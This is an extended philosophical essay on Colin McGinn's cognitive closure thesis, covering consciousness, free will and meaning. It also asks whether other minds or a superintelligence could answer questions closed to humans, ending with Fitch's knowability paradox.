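McGinn (1993) partly answers this in *Problems in Philosophy*. He grants that some physics is hard to make sense of. Quantum theory is puzzling in places, and Newton was unhappy with his own idea of gravity because it seemed occult. McGinn suggests that these theories trouble us because they do not explain things by the rearrangement of parts. He may be right, but physicists still found the theories and use them every day. If P is like gravity or a quantum state, we could discover it even if we never found it intuitive.

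Fields and curved space-time do not refute the looser version, because physicists introduced them to explain physical observations. But the looser version leaves out the evidence about consciousness that we get from our own experience and from what other people tell us about theirs. Researchers can use this evidence when they study the brain.

Owen Flanagan, who gave the mysterians their name, proposes roughly this approach. *The mysterianism of Owen Flanagan's normative mind science* (Leidenhag, 2018) describes his "natural method" of collecting people's reports of how things seem to them, psychologists' findings about what the mind does, and neuroscientists' findings about the brain, then adjusting all three until they fit together. Flanagan compares this with the way physicists infer electrons, which nobody can see, from the tracks in a cloud chamber.

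For example, if someone looks at a different picture with each eye, they usually see one picture for a few seconds and then the other, although the pictures haven't changed. Researchers can look for brain activity that changes when the person reports a switch. They are then trying to explain a link between brain activity and experience, and that link isn't purely physical data in McGinn's sense. Arias Domínguez adds that neuroscientists who study memory and attention already need the concept of consciousness to design their experiments and discuss the results.

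McGinn's closest reply is that we cannot bridge the gap by applying concepts from one side to the other, because neither kind of concept is adequate. This reply would apply to a theory that merely paired brain states with experiences. Leidenhag, who is not a mysterian, also thinks that Flanagan falls short of an explanation and that Flanagan's position becomes its own form of mysterianism.

But McGinn relies on the two kinds of evidence together. He believes in P because brain states and experiences go together and something must explain why. This is an inference to the best explanation from the combined evidence that step 5 ignores. He could answer that it tells us only what P does, not what P is, but discoveries often begin that way. Biologists spoke of genes as whatever passes on inherited traits decades before anyone knew what genes were made of. McGinn would no doubt point out that genes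 turned out to be molecules, which are in space, so this example cannot settle the matter.

He also allows that people can understand how two things are connected even if they learn about them through different faculties. De Léon's example is counting the apples in a basket once by touch and once by sight, and knowing whether the two counts agree. If we can combine what we learn through different faculties, McGinn has to show more than that introspection and perception each fail alone.

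Mathematics may also be a source of concepts. McGinn says that mathematical concepts do not seem to come from perception or introspection, and he uses this to imagine a quite different kind of mind that might grasp P. But humans have mathematical concepts too, and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has tried to use them in his integrated information theory. He starts from general features of experience, such as its unity, and looks for mathematically defined features of physical systems that could correspond to them. In a 2024 post that Kuhn quotes, McGinn dismisses "holistic meta-programs of information integration" as magical mechanisms and tells his readers to look hard at the brain's actual wiring. Tononi's theory may well be false, but nobody could have formed it by picturing smaller versions of brain cells, so people can form concepts of a kind that the simple version would rule out.

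The looser version has another difficulty. If physical explanations of what the brain does never need P, then P seems to make no difference to what the brain does, including when the brain makes someone say "that hurts". McGinn rejects the view that consciousness has no effects. But if P does affect what people do, a complete explanation of their behaviour would have to include it, and purely physical evidence could lead scientists to P.

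### What would count as an explanation

According to Garcia, McGinn says in *The Mysterious Flame* that an explanation of consciousness would have to make its link to the brain as obvious as the fact that bachelors are unmarried. Nobody needs evidence about bachelors to know this, because being unmarried is part of the concept. McGinn wants a similar link between the concept of pain and some concept of the brain, so that anyone who had both concepts could see why the one must come with the other. Even a complete list of which brain states go with which experiences would not satisfy him, because those are the facts he wants explained.

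Flanagan thinks this standard is far too high. Few would deny that Newton's law of gravity explained something, though nobody could have deduced from the concept of mass that masses attract each other. Neuroscientists might similarly discover precise laws for predicting a person's experiences from the state of their brain. If such laws count as an answer, humans may well find them.

McGinn would say that such laws still don't explain why the brain gives rise to experience at all, and many people share his sense that something would be missing. But with a standard this high, it is hard to see how any property of the brain could meet it. He rejects the known properties because we can fully describe them without seeing why they should produce experience, and it is not obvious why an unknown property would be different. McGinn answers that some property must explain experience, since otherwise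 consciousness would be a miracle.

### Theories without a hidden property

According to Garcia, a claim of closure is justified only if it is at least as plausible as every explanation already available. So McGinn needs all the existing theories of consciousness to fail. Garcia thinks McGinn rejects dualism, the view that the mind is a separate, non-physical thing, without considering it fairly. Other philosophers agree with McGinn that consciousness is not supernatural but deny that the brain has the kind of hidden property he describes. If one of them is right, a cleverer or stranger mind would have something other than that property to discover, or perhaps nothing.

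Identity theorists say that experiences are brain processes, just as water is H₂O. If they are right, asking what extra property enables the brain to produce pain is a mistake, like asking how H₂O produces water. Flanagan holds a similar view. Closer to Truth's *Flanagan’s Constructive Naturalism* quotes him as saying that mind and brain are one thing seen from two perspectives, so the gap between them is only in our knowledge.

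McGinn argues that someone could know everything about a brain and nothing about the experiences that go with it. A critic could reply that people can know a lot about water without knowing that it is H₂O, even though water is H₂O. McGinn answers that we can separate how water appears to us from what it is, but we can't do this with pain, because a pain is nothing more than how it feels.

The philosopher David Papineau thinks the difficulty comes from our concepts. In *Reply to Kirk and Melnyk* (2003), he discusses what he calls the "intuition of distinctness", the persistent feeling that experiences must be something more than brain processes. On his view, we have a special kind of concept for our own experiences, so we can think about the same process in two very different ways.

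In 1989 McGinn considered a similar suggestion, that we may already have the explanation but fail to recognise it because we know the brain through perception and our experiences through introspection. He replied that if God revealed P, the property that explains consciousness, to us, we would surely no longer be puzzled. This reply assumes that P exists, which identity theorists deny.

If they are right, there is no further fact about why pain is the brain process it is. Another mind could still find out which brain process each experience is, and whether anything in an octopus's brain is pain. Those questions may be very hard, but they look like problems rather than mysteries.

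Illusionists such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish accept that people see, feel and suffer in the ordinary sense, but deny that these states have the private, indescribable qualities that seem so hard to explain. They think the brain misrepresents its own activity as having these qualities.

In a 2026 post, which Kuhn reports, McGinn says that supporters of most standard theories of mind have tacitly denied that minds, as we ordinarily understand them, exist, while looking for a way to go on talking about them. He thinks they were driven to this because they could find no direct answer and concluded that there was none. Closure makes this denial unnecessary, since there may be an answer that we cannot find.

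McGinn is right that the conclusion does not follow. But illusionists also have a positive argument, and McGinn's own view of the brain supports it. If physical causes explain everything people do, they explain why people insist that their experiences have indescribable qualities. People would insist on this whether or not it was true, so their insistence is poor evidence for it. McGinn would answer that he knows about his own pain directly, rather than inferring it from what he says. The dispute tends to stop there because illusionists think this feeling of direct knowledge is part of the illusion.

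Researchers would still have to discover how the brain creates the illusion. This is a question for ordinary psychology and neuroscience, though people might find the answer impossible to believe. A mind not subject to the illusion could find the answer easy to accept and might not understand why the question had puzzled us.

In *Locating Consciousness*, Clark accepts that experience is real but thinks there is no hidden property to find. On his view, sensory qualities are the terms in which we represent the world, and he argues that we should not expect to find those terms among the things they represent. If he is right, a cleverer investigator would find no more than we do, because the same would be true of anyone who knows the world by representing it.

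Panpsychists, by contrast, hold that consciousness, or some very simple form of it, is a basic feature of matter. Many of them argue that physicists describe how matter behaves but not what it is in itself, and that its inner nature may be mental. *A quasi-materialist, quasi-dualist solution to the mind-body problem* defends a related view, on which the properties that make up physical objects are really mental.

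In 1989 McGinn called panpsychism extravagant but not supernatural, and he assumed without argument that it was inadequate. He has since argued that matter is not inherently conscious, because a universe with our physical laws could have existed without consciousness. Panpsychists need not accept this argument. If the inner nature of our matter is mental, a universe without consciousness would have to contain a different kind of matter, even if that matter obeyed the same laws.

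Panpsychism leaves more for another mind to discover than the other rivals do. Even if every particle in a brain has some faint experience, we would still need to know how billions of them add up to one person's toothache. Philosophers call this the combination problem, and it's at least as baffling as McGinn's original question of how experience arises. Its solution could be closed to us for similar reasons.

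### Which steps carry the weight

Much of McGinn's argument is easy to accept. An optimist can agree that nobody will find P by introspection or by staring at brain tissue, and can set aside the bat example. The disagreement is mostly about two claims. One is that an explanation must make the link between brain and experience obvious. Anyone who would settle for reliable laws, or who thinks experiences just are brain processes, has much less reason to think humans need help.

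The other claim is that people could never form the concepts such an explanation requires, even by combining everything they know about brains and experiences with any mathematics they could invent. The principle of homogeneity is supposed to establish this, but the simple version is false and the looser version does not account for the combined evidence from brains and experiences. Without the principle, McGinn can say only that nothing anyone has thought of so far seems to work.

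McGinn's strategy is to work out exactly what it would take to answer a question, then check whether human minds can supply it. De Léon thinks this strategy is promising in general, but he says it would require a far more developed theory of how people form concepts than McGinn offers. He also wonders how we could begin to specify the knowledge we would need if that knowledge is beyond our reach.

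## Free will, meaning and the wider theory of why philosophy is hard

De Léon thought the argument about consciousness needed a better theory of how people form concepts. McGinn sketches one in *Problems in Philosophy* and uses it to argue that consciousness is one of several subjects beyond our understanding. The others are the self, free will, meaning, and how we know things, whether through experience or, as in mathematics, without it. He does not claim that his theory covers everything philosophers discuss, and he asks readers to take it seriously rather than to believe it.

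### Why philosophy would seem deep

According to transcendental naturalism, these subjects are real and as natural as digestion, but we cannot understand them. McGinn thinks philosophical questions seem deep because we mistake a gap in our abilities for something strange in the world. A species with the abilities we lack might find these questions no deeper than elementary geometry.

McGinn thinks this explains the slow progress of philosophy better than two popular views. If philosophy were an early stage of science, he argues, it should look more like a successful science by now. If philosophers only had to spell out what our concepts involve, their work should be easy, since we already have the concepts. In *The Problem of Philosophy*, he compares us to people trying to fly by flapping their arms. The sensible conclusion is that humans have the wrong bodies for it, even if someone can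 always insist that nobody has flapped in the right way yet. The comparison is less discouraging than he intends, because people now use machines to fly.

In *Mysteries and Scandals*, Pérez (2005) objects that scientists have already answered some old philosophical questions, such as what the physical world consists of and how the universe began. McGinn had anticipated this objection. He uses "science" for the questions that suit our minds and "philosophy" for those that don't, so by his definition a question that scientists answer was never philosophical. This protects his theory from Pérez's examples, but it means that we can't call a question philosophical until we know whether people can answer it. Two thousand years ago, nobody could have said whether the question of what matter consists of was philosophical in this sense, and we can't yet say whether the question of free will is.

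### Understanding things by their parts

McGinn conjectures that people make sense of a subject by finding its simplest elements and seeing how they combine under laws or rules. He calls this way of thinking CALM, short for "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings". The mappings are the rules that lead from one arrangement to another.

Geometry is his clearest case. Three diagonals from one corner divide a regular hexagon into four triangles. The angles of any triangle add up to 180 degrees, so the hexagon's angles add up to 4 × 180, or 720 degrees. A regular polygon with *n* sides divides into *n* − 2 triangles in the same way, so you can work out the angles of a forty-sided figure without having seen one.

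Chemistry works similarly. A methane molecule has one carbon atom and four hydrogen atoms. When it burns, it reacts with two oxygen molecules of two atoms each, and the nine atoms regroup as one molecule of carbon dioxide and two of water. Water appears where there was none before, but this is not mysterious to anyone who knows what water is made of and how atoms bond.

In his 1994 paper, McGinn suggests that we owe this way of thinking to language, in which separate words combine into endlessly many sentences. Chomsky had proposed that our ability with numbers is a by-product of language, since numbers also form an endless series of separate items. McGinn adds that the same ability, combined with the way we see things in space, could have given us physics. The philosopher Carol Rovane reminded McGinn of a passage in which Chomsky comes close to saying this. Rovane's *Comment on McGinn's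 "the problem of philosophy"* (1994) and McGinn's *Reply to Carol Rovane* (1994) appeared alongside the paper.

McGinn can use this account to answer people who point out that our ancestors did not need physics either. He can say that language and eyesight gave us the capacity for physics as a by-product, but not the capacity for philosophy. He writes that philosophy exists because "not everything you are interested in resembles what you say and see".

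He finds that philosophy's central subjects do not fit the pattern. A pain does not seem to be an arrangement of brain cells, and a decision is not the sum of the desires that came before it, since people can resist their desires. Numbers have no location and no effects, so no law of the usual kind can link them to the brain of someone who knows about them.

CALM is more useful than a bare claim that we have limits, because it is supposed to predict where they are. But it is unclear what counts as combination. Newton's theory of gravity has laws but does not work by rearranging parts. If having laws is enough for it to count as CALM, a theory of free choice might count too. If Newton's theory doesn't count, people can evidently devise theories that go beyond CALM.

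It is also hard to tell in advance which subjects will fit. Before Gregor Mendel's pea experiments in the nineteenth century, inheritance looked like a blending of the parents' traits. Mendel showed that separate units, combining by simple rules, could explain the traits he studied. Nobody has found anything similar for choices or pains, but the same was true of inheritance before Mendel.

### Four unsatisfying answers

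McGinn thinks debates about these subjects keep returning to the same four answers, which he labels DIME. Philosophers domesticate the puzzling thing by explaining it as something more ordinary, declare it irreducible, appeal to something magical, or eliminate it by denying that it exists.

| Response | Free will | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Domesticate | A free choice is one that a person's own beliefs and desires cause, or one that begins with a random event in the brain | A word's meaning is a mental image, a causal link with things in the world, or a pattern of use |
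| Irreducible | People have the power to choose, and nothing further explains it | Words and thoughts refer to things, and nothing further explains it |
| Magical | An immaterial soul makes the choice, outside the laws of nature | The soul met the meanings of words in another realm before birth, as Plato held |
| Eliminate | Nobody ever chooses freely | There is no fact about what anyone means |

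McGinn objects to each of these answers. Domesticating theories leave out what was puzzling. People who call a thing irreducible do not say how it depends on the brain. Appeals to magic explain nothing, and in the case of free will they don't avoid the original difficulty, because either something determines what a soul chooses or nothing does. Denying that free will or meaning exists conflicts with what we constantly take for granted. So people who become dissatisfied with one answer move on to the next, and eventually return to the one they started with.

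McGinn's proposed solution is closure, the idea that human minds cannot grasp the true explanation of free will or meaning. If he is right, philosophers will keep forcing these subjects into concepts that do not suit them, or giving up on them. We can still accept that free will and meaning exist without being able to say what they are.

Pérez replies that the failure of the answers so far does not show that we cannot find one. She adds that closure is itself a philosophical answer, so it has to compete with the other four rather than simply replace them. McGinn would accept much of this. He says he is not trying to refute the four answers and is writing for readers who already find them unsatisfactory. But many philosophers are satisfied with one of them, especially about free will.

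### What an explanation of free will would have to explain

Suppose Anna orders tea, and we believe she could have ordered coffee. If determinists are right that earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything, she was always going to order tea. If nothing settled her order, it seems to have been an accident.

According to McGinn, a solution would have to explain what kind of power Anna has when she could order either drink, what about her gives her this power, and how her brain makes it possible. It would also have to show how this power is compatible with her brain obeying physical laws, whether or not those laws are deterministic.

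McGinn argues that the idea of free will does not contradict itself. If it did, there would be nothing to explain, and an appeal to closure could not defend it. When we call a choice free, he says, we mean that the person's desires and other attitudes did not settle it. Two people with exactly the same attitudes could still choose differently, because people can resist even strong desires. But he holds that two physically identical people would have to choose the same thing, and that calling a choice free does not deny this. If Anna and someone with exactly her attitudes order different drinks, they must differ physically, but the difference need not show up in what either of them wants. McGinn concludes that free will, as we ordinarily think of it, is compatible with physical determinism.

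It is hard to see why this would make the choice Anna's own. A physical difference unrelated to her reasons determines which drink she orders, so her choice sounds like a quirk of her brain. McGinn would answer that we know too little about how choices arise from brains to draw this conclusion. He may be right, but he could give the same answer to almost any objection.

If McGinn's argument works, he has solved part of the problem by ordinary philosophical means. Many people worry about free will mainly because they suspect that physical laws rule it out, and McGinn says that those laws do not. Only the question of how choosing works would then be closed to us.

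Compatibilists, who hold that free will is compatible with determinism, generally think there is no such mystery. Most philosophers in the survey Chalmers discusses sided with them. On one traditional version of the view, Anna could have ordered coffee because she would have done so if she had wanted to. This would have been false if the café had run out of coffee. On this view, a free choice comes from a person's own beliefs and desires in the right way, and psychologists can study how that happens.

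McGinn objects that if desires cause a choice the way a blow breaks glass, the person has no real power to choose anything else. Dennett doubts that we need such a power. His example is Martin Luther, who reportedly said "I can do no other" when he broke with the Church. Luther was taking full responsibility for what he did, not making an excuse. Someone whose values determine what they do seems, if anything, more in control than someone who might choose either way.

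McGinn can insist that compatibilists have left something out, as many people feel they have, but this is difficult to check because on his own view nobody can say what is missing.

He also claims David Hume as a forerunner. Hume wrote that the means by which the will moves the body "must for ever escape our most diligent inquiry". But Hume was also a compatibilist who thought the long dispute about freedom was mostly about words. So someone can believe that we will never understand how the will works without believing that free will itself is a mystery.

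### A mystery or a confusion?

In a 1989 footnote, when McGinn still thought the concept of free will was incoherent, he wrote that he did not believe any unknowable property reconciles free will with determinism or indeterminism. He found it much more reasonable to deny that free will exists than to deny that consciousness does. He also thought the puzzle about how we can know anything about numbers came from the nature of numbers, not from our limits. By 1993 he had reclassified both problems as mysteries.

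McGinn says he came to apply closure more widely through further reflection, not because of any discovery. He came to see it as a fallacy to conclude that something does not exist because we cannot make sense of it. He is right, but it would be just as wrong to conclude that the thing exists and is beyond us, because every attempt to answer an incoherent question would fail too.

To show that a question is confused, someone has to identify the confusion. The question of what time it is on the Sun, for example, stops being puzzling once you see what clock time depends on. For free will, someone would have to derive a contradiction from what people ordinarily mean by it. The usual argument does not quite do that, because it assumes that a choice must be random if nothing earlier determines it. McGinn says in a note that he does not endorse this assumption.

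It is harder to show that a question is a mystery, because that takes good reasons to think both that it has an answer and that we cannot reach it. Most people find it very hard to doubt that there is something to explain about consciousness. Free will is easier to doubt, as McGinn did in 1989, so the case for calling it a mystery is weaker.

Another kind of mind might be able to explain free will if it is a mystery. If the concept is incoherent, that mind could only show us where we went wrong, which we may be able to work out for ourselves. The difference also affects praise and blame. McGinn agrees with Kant that we can hold people responsible without understanding free will, provided it exists, but this justification fails if the concept is incoherent. Since even McGinn changed his mind without any new discovery, we should not be confident about whether free will is a mystery or an incoherent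 concept.

### What ties a word to the things it means

To show why meaning is puzzling, McGinn borrows the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of the plus sign. Suppose Ben has never added a number as large as 57. All his uses of the sign so far fit addition, but they also fit a strange rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. We are sure that Ben means addition, so that 68 + 57 is 125 and not 5. The puzzle is what fact about Ben makes this true.

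Ben's past sums do not settle which rule he means, because they fit both. Nothing that goes through his mind seems to settle it either. McGinn remarks that meaning something by a word is not an identifiable experience like a pain or a tickle. Nor can we rely on the answers Ben would give if we asked him, because he would get some sums wrong and others are so long that he would die before finishing them. What he means determines which answers are correct, whatever he would actually say.

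An explanation of meaning would therefore have to identify something about a finite person, perhaps including their links to the world, that picks out the correct uses of a word from endlessly many possible ones. It would also have to explain how that person can still use the word incorrectly.

Fodor has tried to explain what makes a word mean what it does. Roughly, he says that "cow" means cow because cows cause people to think or say it. Horses seen on dark nights sometimes cause this too, so Fodor adds that they do so only because cows do, and not the other way round. McGinn replies that such a theory may match the pattern of correct and mistaken uses without explaining it. Perhaps the horse cases depend on the cow cases only because the word already means cow. This is a reasonable worry about Fodor's theory, but it does not show that no human could produce a better one.

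CALM works for one part of meaning. Given the meanings of "brown" and "cow", linguists can explain what "brown cow" means, and they can do the same for sentences nobody has ever used. They cannot explain in this way how "cow" comes to mean anything. This is perhaps McGinn's best evidence for CALM, because theorists have succeeded with the part that involves combination and struggled with the rest. But they may have solved the easier part first.

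McGinn also thinks the problems of meaning and free will are connected. What people mean seems to depend partly on how they use words, and using words is a free act. If so, we may not fully understand meaning until we understand free will.

### Does the mind have separate compartments?

Children soon learn to talk about what people want, mean and choose, yet adults cannot explain what any of these things are. To explain this, McGinn supposes that the mind has modules suited to different jobs, including one for making sense of other people in everyday life and another for theorising. He sees no reason to expect the theorising module to be able to explain the concepts of the everyday one, and compares using it for this to trying to pump blood with the kidneys. He argues similarly about meaning, saying that we evolved to represent things that affect our survival, such as objects and other people,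 and not to understand how representing works.

Pérez objects that this argument would also rule out sciences that already exist. McGinn thinks children also have modules for language and everyday physics, yet linguists have developed theories of grammar, and physicists have gone far beyond our everyday ideas about objects. McGinn needs to explain why theorists can get beyond everyday concepts in these cases but not when they study the mind. He can't say that the mind is a stranger kind of thing, because he insists that it is as natural as everything else.

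McGinn's best answer is CALM (combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings), his account of how human minds understand things. He can say that grammar and physics are largely about how parts combine, and that the philosophical questions about the mind are not. Pérez thinks this makes philosophical subjects special after all, but this criticism seems unfair, because human minds may be unsuited to a subject even though there is nothing odd about either.

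Pérez is more convincing when she says that CALM lacks evidence. She compares McGinn's picture with Fodor's and Pinker's accounts of mental modules, which are more detailed. For Fodor, modules do jobs such as seeing colours and recognising sentences, but general thinking is not modular. Pinker believes in many more modules and accepts McGinn's view of philosophy, but he does not think we have a module for science. Neither describes a faculty of theoretical reasoning that works only by combining parts. So even if the mind is modular, it does not follow that free will or meaning is beyond it.

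### The meaning of life

The meaning of life, unlike the meaning of words, looks like what McGinn calls an "issue", a question about values that science could not settle.

Questions about the meaning of life are partly factual. If a god made humans for a purpose, for example, we might be unable to discover that. But knowing the purpose would not necessarily tell us how to live. Thomas Nagel imagines that we learn other creatures bred the human race for food. We would then know what we were for, but this would not give our lives meaning.

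The rest of the question is about what makes a life worth living. If that depends on what the person asking cares about, a non-human intelligence has no hidden fact to find. It could still point out that two of the person's aims conflict, or that a career is unlikely to bring what they want, but so could a perceptive friend. The person would still have to decide what mattered most.

Some philosophers think instead that there are truths about what is good or right regardless of what anyone cares about. McGinn leaves room for this view. He says ethical knowledge provokes the same four responses as free will and meaning, because it is hard to see how facts about what *ought* to be so could affect our minds when only what *is* so can cause anything. If such truths exist, some might be closed to us, and another kind of mind might know them.

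## What kind of mind could solve what we cannot

Some people think that if human minds cannot reach the answers about consciousness, free will and meaning, that is a reason to create better minds. Torres (2014), in *Transhumanism and Philosophy*, points out that whether a question is a problem or a mystery depends on the mind that asks it, and infers that a superintelligence, meaning a mind far more intelligent than any human, could have concepts that we can never have. Torres quotes the philosopher Mark Walker, who says that instead of us abandoning philosophy, "philosophy ought to abandon us", so that smarter thinkers can take it over.

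The word "potentially" matters because, as McGinn notes, a question beyond one kind of creature could be beyond every other kind as well.

The familiar examples of closure, such as the armadillo's trouble with arithmetic, are all relative, meaning that some other mind can answer the question. We could hardly have found any other kind, because to show that an animal is closed to an answer, someone has to know the answer. An absolutely closed question would look to us just like one that nobody had answered yet.

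### A mind that thinks about pain as we think about numbers

According to McGinn, we cannot explain consciousness because our concepts of mind and brain come from introspection and perception. On this view, if every possible mind has to form its concepts in these ways, no mind could understand how it is related to its own body. If not, some minds might find the problem easy.

McGinn thinks we can "just about make sense of" a mind that forms concepts without relying on perception or introspection, because we seem to do so ourselves in mathematics. Nobody has seen the number seven or found it by introspection, yet we can work out by reasoning alone (*a priori*) that it is prime. McGinn imagines a mind that forms all its concepts this way, including those of the brain and of experience. Such a mind might see that a certain brain state has to come with pain, much as we see that seven has to be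 prime. He suggests that this may be how we should think of God's understanding of mind and body.

McGinn says that a mind able to solve the problem would have to be very different from ours and from any we can easily imagine. He does not claim that such a mind is possible, so he leaves open whether the problem is absolutely insoluble. In 1993 he added that a being who could answer our philosophical questions might use methods we cannot conceive of even in rough outline.

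McGinn's idea of an *a priori* mind, which forms every concept by pure reasoning, fits badly with some of his other views. His bat argument assumes that a creature can form the concept of an experience only if it has experiences of that kind. We get our concept of pain by feeling pain and noticing what it is like. The *a priori* mind would not have that concept, so it is unclear whether it could understand what we want it to explain. McGinn could reply that it would have a different and better concept of pain, but he doesn't say what that would be.

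His later theory makes the idea even harder to accept. In 1993 he argued that we fail at philosophy because we understand things by seeing how their parts combine, and he gave mathematics as one of the clearest examples. A mind that thought about brains as we think about numbers might therefore fail for the same reason we do. By then he also considered our knowledge of numbers a mystery, so his only model for a mind that could solve the problem is an ability he thinks we can't explain. None of this rules out such a mind, but we know very little about how it would think, except that it would not rely on seeing how parts combine.

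*Problems in Philosophy* also suggests a less exotic kind of mind, one with several independent ways of observing its own experiences. We learn about a chair by walking round it, touching it and looking at it from different distances, but we have only one way of attending to a pain. McGinn compares this to studying a chair with our eyes fixed two inches from one of its arms. He thinks experiences have a hidden structure that connects them to the brain, and that our introspection is too limited to reveal it. If he is right, a creature with more ways of observing its experiences might notice what we miss. It would still rely on perception and introspection, but its introspection would be much better than ours.

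### Why more intelligence might not help

In a footnote to the 1989 paper, McGinn says that the mind-body problem will still stump our descendants, however large their frontal lobes become, if they form their concepts through perception and introspection. He thinks the problem is hard because of its type, not its size.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his 2014 book. The distinction helps to show what McGinn is ruling out. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is especially good at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster.

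A speed superintelligence could do a million years of human philosophy in much less time. But McGinn predicts that in a million years philosophers will still be having the same basic disputes. If he is right, this superintelligence would only reach the same stalemate sooner.

A collective superintelligence might do better if its members differed enough from one another, because a thousand copies of one mind would share its blind spots. A group that included a creature with concepts the others lacked might get further, but only because that creature could already do something the others could not.

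A quality superintelligence sounds more promising, but to solve the problem it would have to avoid forming its concepts of mind and brain in the ways that McGinn thinks are inadequate. Bostrom's term describes what such a mind can achieve, not how it thinks, so a quality superintelligence could be far better than us at physics and still form those concepts as we do.

Speed and memory would help less if McGinn is right about what stops us. In *Problems in Philosophy* he describes conscious reason as "serial, slow and sensory", because we concentrate on one problem at a time, work more slowly than computers, and find it hard to think in ways that depart from how the world appears to us. Faster minds or larger groups could overcome the first two limits, but not necessarily the third, which is closer to what he blamed in 1989. But he also allows that a question could be closed to a mind simply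 because it is too complex, and then a larger mind might be enough.

Torres gives an example of what a larger memory could do. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought the aim of philosophy was to see how everything humanity knows fits together. Nobody can do this, because nobody has time to learn more than a tiny fraction of it. A mind that remembered everything and worked very quickly might manage it without having any new kind of thought.

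A mind that could answer the philosophical questions we cannot might not seem especially clever. McGinn imagines creatures who settled these questions early in their history but made very slow progress in physics. They would have no separate subject of philosophy, and might find their explanation of consciousness rather trivial. He agrees with Chomsky that a mind's strengths in some areas tend to bring weaknesses in others. If that is right, tests of mathematical and scientific ability could be a poor way to find a mind that is good at philosophy.

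McGinn also warns that humans might have to give up much of what is distinctive about human nature to gain this ability. He says we would be wise to hesitate if Satan offered us the exchange.

### Do our brains and genes already have the answers?

McGinn suggests that something inside us may already have solved these problems. On his view, which he calls epistemic pluralism, conscious reason is only one of the systems in a person that carry information, and others may be better suited to some subjects. For example, people follow rules of grammar that they can't state, and linguists struggle to work out what their own language faculty already contains.

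One of McGinn's candidates is the brain. It has to monitor and control itself, including when it sends us to sleep or makes us feel pain. McGinn thinks it would do this better if it contained a theory of how it works, which might include an explanation of consciousness. His other candidate is our genes. They can't learn from experience as we do, but they hold an enormous amount of information, including instructions for building a creature with a mind. He infers that they may well contain the principles on which consciousness and free will depend, even though we cannot read those principles in our own cells.

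If he is right, these questions are only relatively closed, since a natural system already has the answers. He concludes that we may need "less conscious reason not more" to find them.

But something can produce a result without containing an explanation of it. A bread recipe works even if it contains no chemistry and the baker knows none. McGinn admits in a note that genes could produce consciousness by specifying only the proteins to assemble. He prefers to say that they also represent the larger things they build, just as a bird represents its nest as a nest and not only as twigs. Even so, a bird can have the idea of a nest without knowing why the nest holds together. Genes could likewise represent consciousness without containing an explanation of it.

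### Would every mind meet the same gap?

Li and Zhang (2025) argue in *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* that some questions about experience are closed to every mind that can represent its own signals. They begin with an imaginary machine in a closed room.

The machine learns about the outside world only through an array of lights, and it does not know how the sensors that control them work. It can press buttons that affect which lights come on next. Some lights are good for it and others are bad, so it looks for groups of lights that predict other groups. For example, the lights that come on when it sees a football predict the lights that come on when it touches one, so it learns to treat the football as a single object. It can also press a button to bring back an earlier group of lights, with an extra light that marks them as a memory. This lets it think about the lights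 themselves as well as the objects that cause them.

The argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. Two machines can describe something objectively only if they can agree on what their words refer to. They can agree about rectangles because both can observe the same one, even if it turns on different lights in each machine.
2. They cannot do this with the lights they remember, because those are inside each machine and there is no outside object for both to observe.
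3. To explain something is to infer a description of it from other descriptions. We can explain why a falling brick broke some glass, for example, by saying that bricks speed up as they fall and that fast, hard objects shatter glass.
4. So no machine of this kind can explain its own lights. It can recognise them and tell them apart, but it cannot describe them objectively or explain them in physical terms.

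Li and Zhang think that our experiences are like the remembered lights. They conclude that nobody can explain why green looks the way it does, because a mind builds its concepts of objects out of its signals and so cannot use those objects to explain the signals. They say this would be true of any mind that could represent its own signals, whether or not it had evolved. They take McGinn to hold, by contrast, that a different evolutionary path might have produced creatures without our limitation, but he left that open.

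The claim that a mind cannot use its concepts to explain the signals it built them from seems wrong. People formed the concept of an eye from what they saw and felt, then used that concept to explain how they see. Li and Zhang could reply that this explains the signals travelling from the eye to the brain but not what it is like to see green. That may be true, but it is the problem we started with, and their argument gives no new reason to think every mind would find it insoluble.

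The argument also depends on the room staying closed. If an engineer opened it, both machines could look at the lights and agree on names for them. Li and Zhang also assume that their machine does not know how its signals arise, but a machine that came with its own wiring diagram would know. They accept that minds with quite different designs might also be conscious, and an argument about one design seems unlikely to show that all of these minds would have the same limit.

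Li and Zhang compare this limit to the one Kurt Gödel discovered in mathematics, but the comparison suggests relative closure. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms and rules capable of a certain amount of arithmetic will leave some arithmetical truth unproved, provided a computer could list the axioms. A stronger set can prove that truth but will leave others unproved. If minds are like this, each may be unable to answer some questions that a different mind could answer.

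If McGinn's bat argument succeeds, other minds might be unable to understand an experience, and so unable to explain it. If Li and Zhang's argument also succeeds, there could be some experiences that no mind could explain.

Even then, many questions would remain answerable. Li and Zhang think it is impossible to explain why a particular experience feels as it does, but they offer their machine as an answer to how a physical system can have experiences at all. Their argument also does not apply to free will or the meaning of words.

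### Truths that no mind could know

Some limits apply to every mind. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that if there is a truth nobody ever knows, there is also a truth nobody *could* know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability*, Hart and McGinn rediscovered the result in 1976, before McGinn wrote about closure.

Suppose an even number of people were standing in the Roman Forum on a certain morning, and nobody ever knows this. Fitch's argument shows that nobody could know the combined truth that the number was even and that nobody ever knows it was.

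1. Suppose someone knows that *p* is true and that nobody ever knows that *p*.
2. Anyone who knows both parts of a statement knows each part, so this person knows that *p*.
3. The person also knows that nobody ever knows that *p*. People can only know what is true, so nobody ever knows that *p*.
4. It follows that someone knows that *p* and that nobody does, which is impossible. So nobody can know the combined statement.

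If K means "someone at some time knows that", the argument shows that K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*) would imply both K*p* and ¬K*p*.

This limit has little to do with cognitive closure. We understand the unknowable statement, so we are not missing a concept. Someone could have found out that *p* by counting the people in the Forum. If nobody ever discovers the correct theory of consciousness, nobody could know both that the theory is correct and that nobody ever knows it. But some mind might still have been able to discover the theory.

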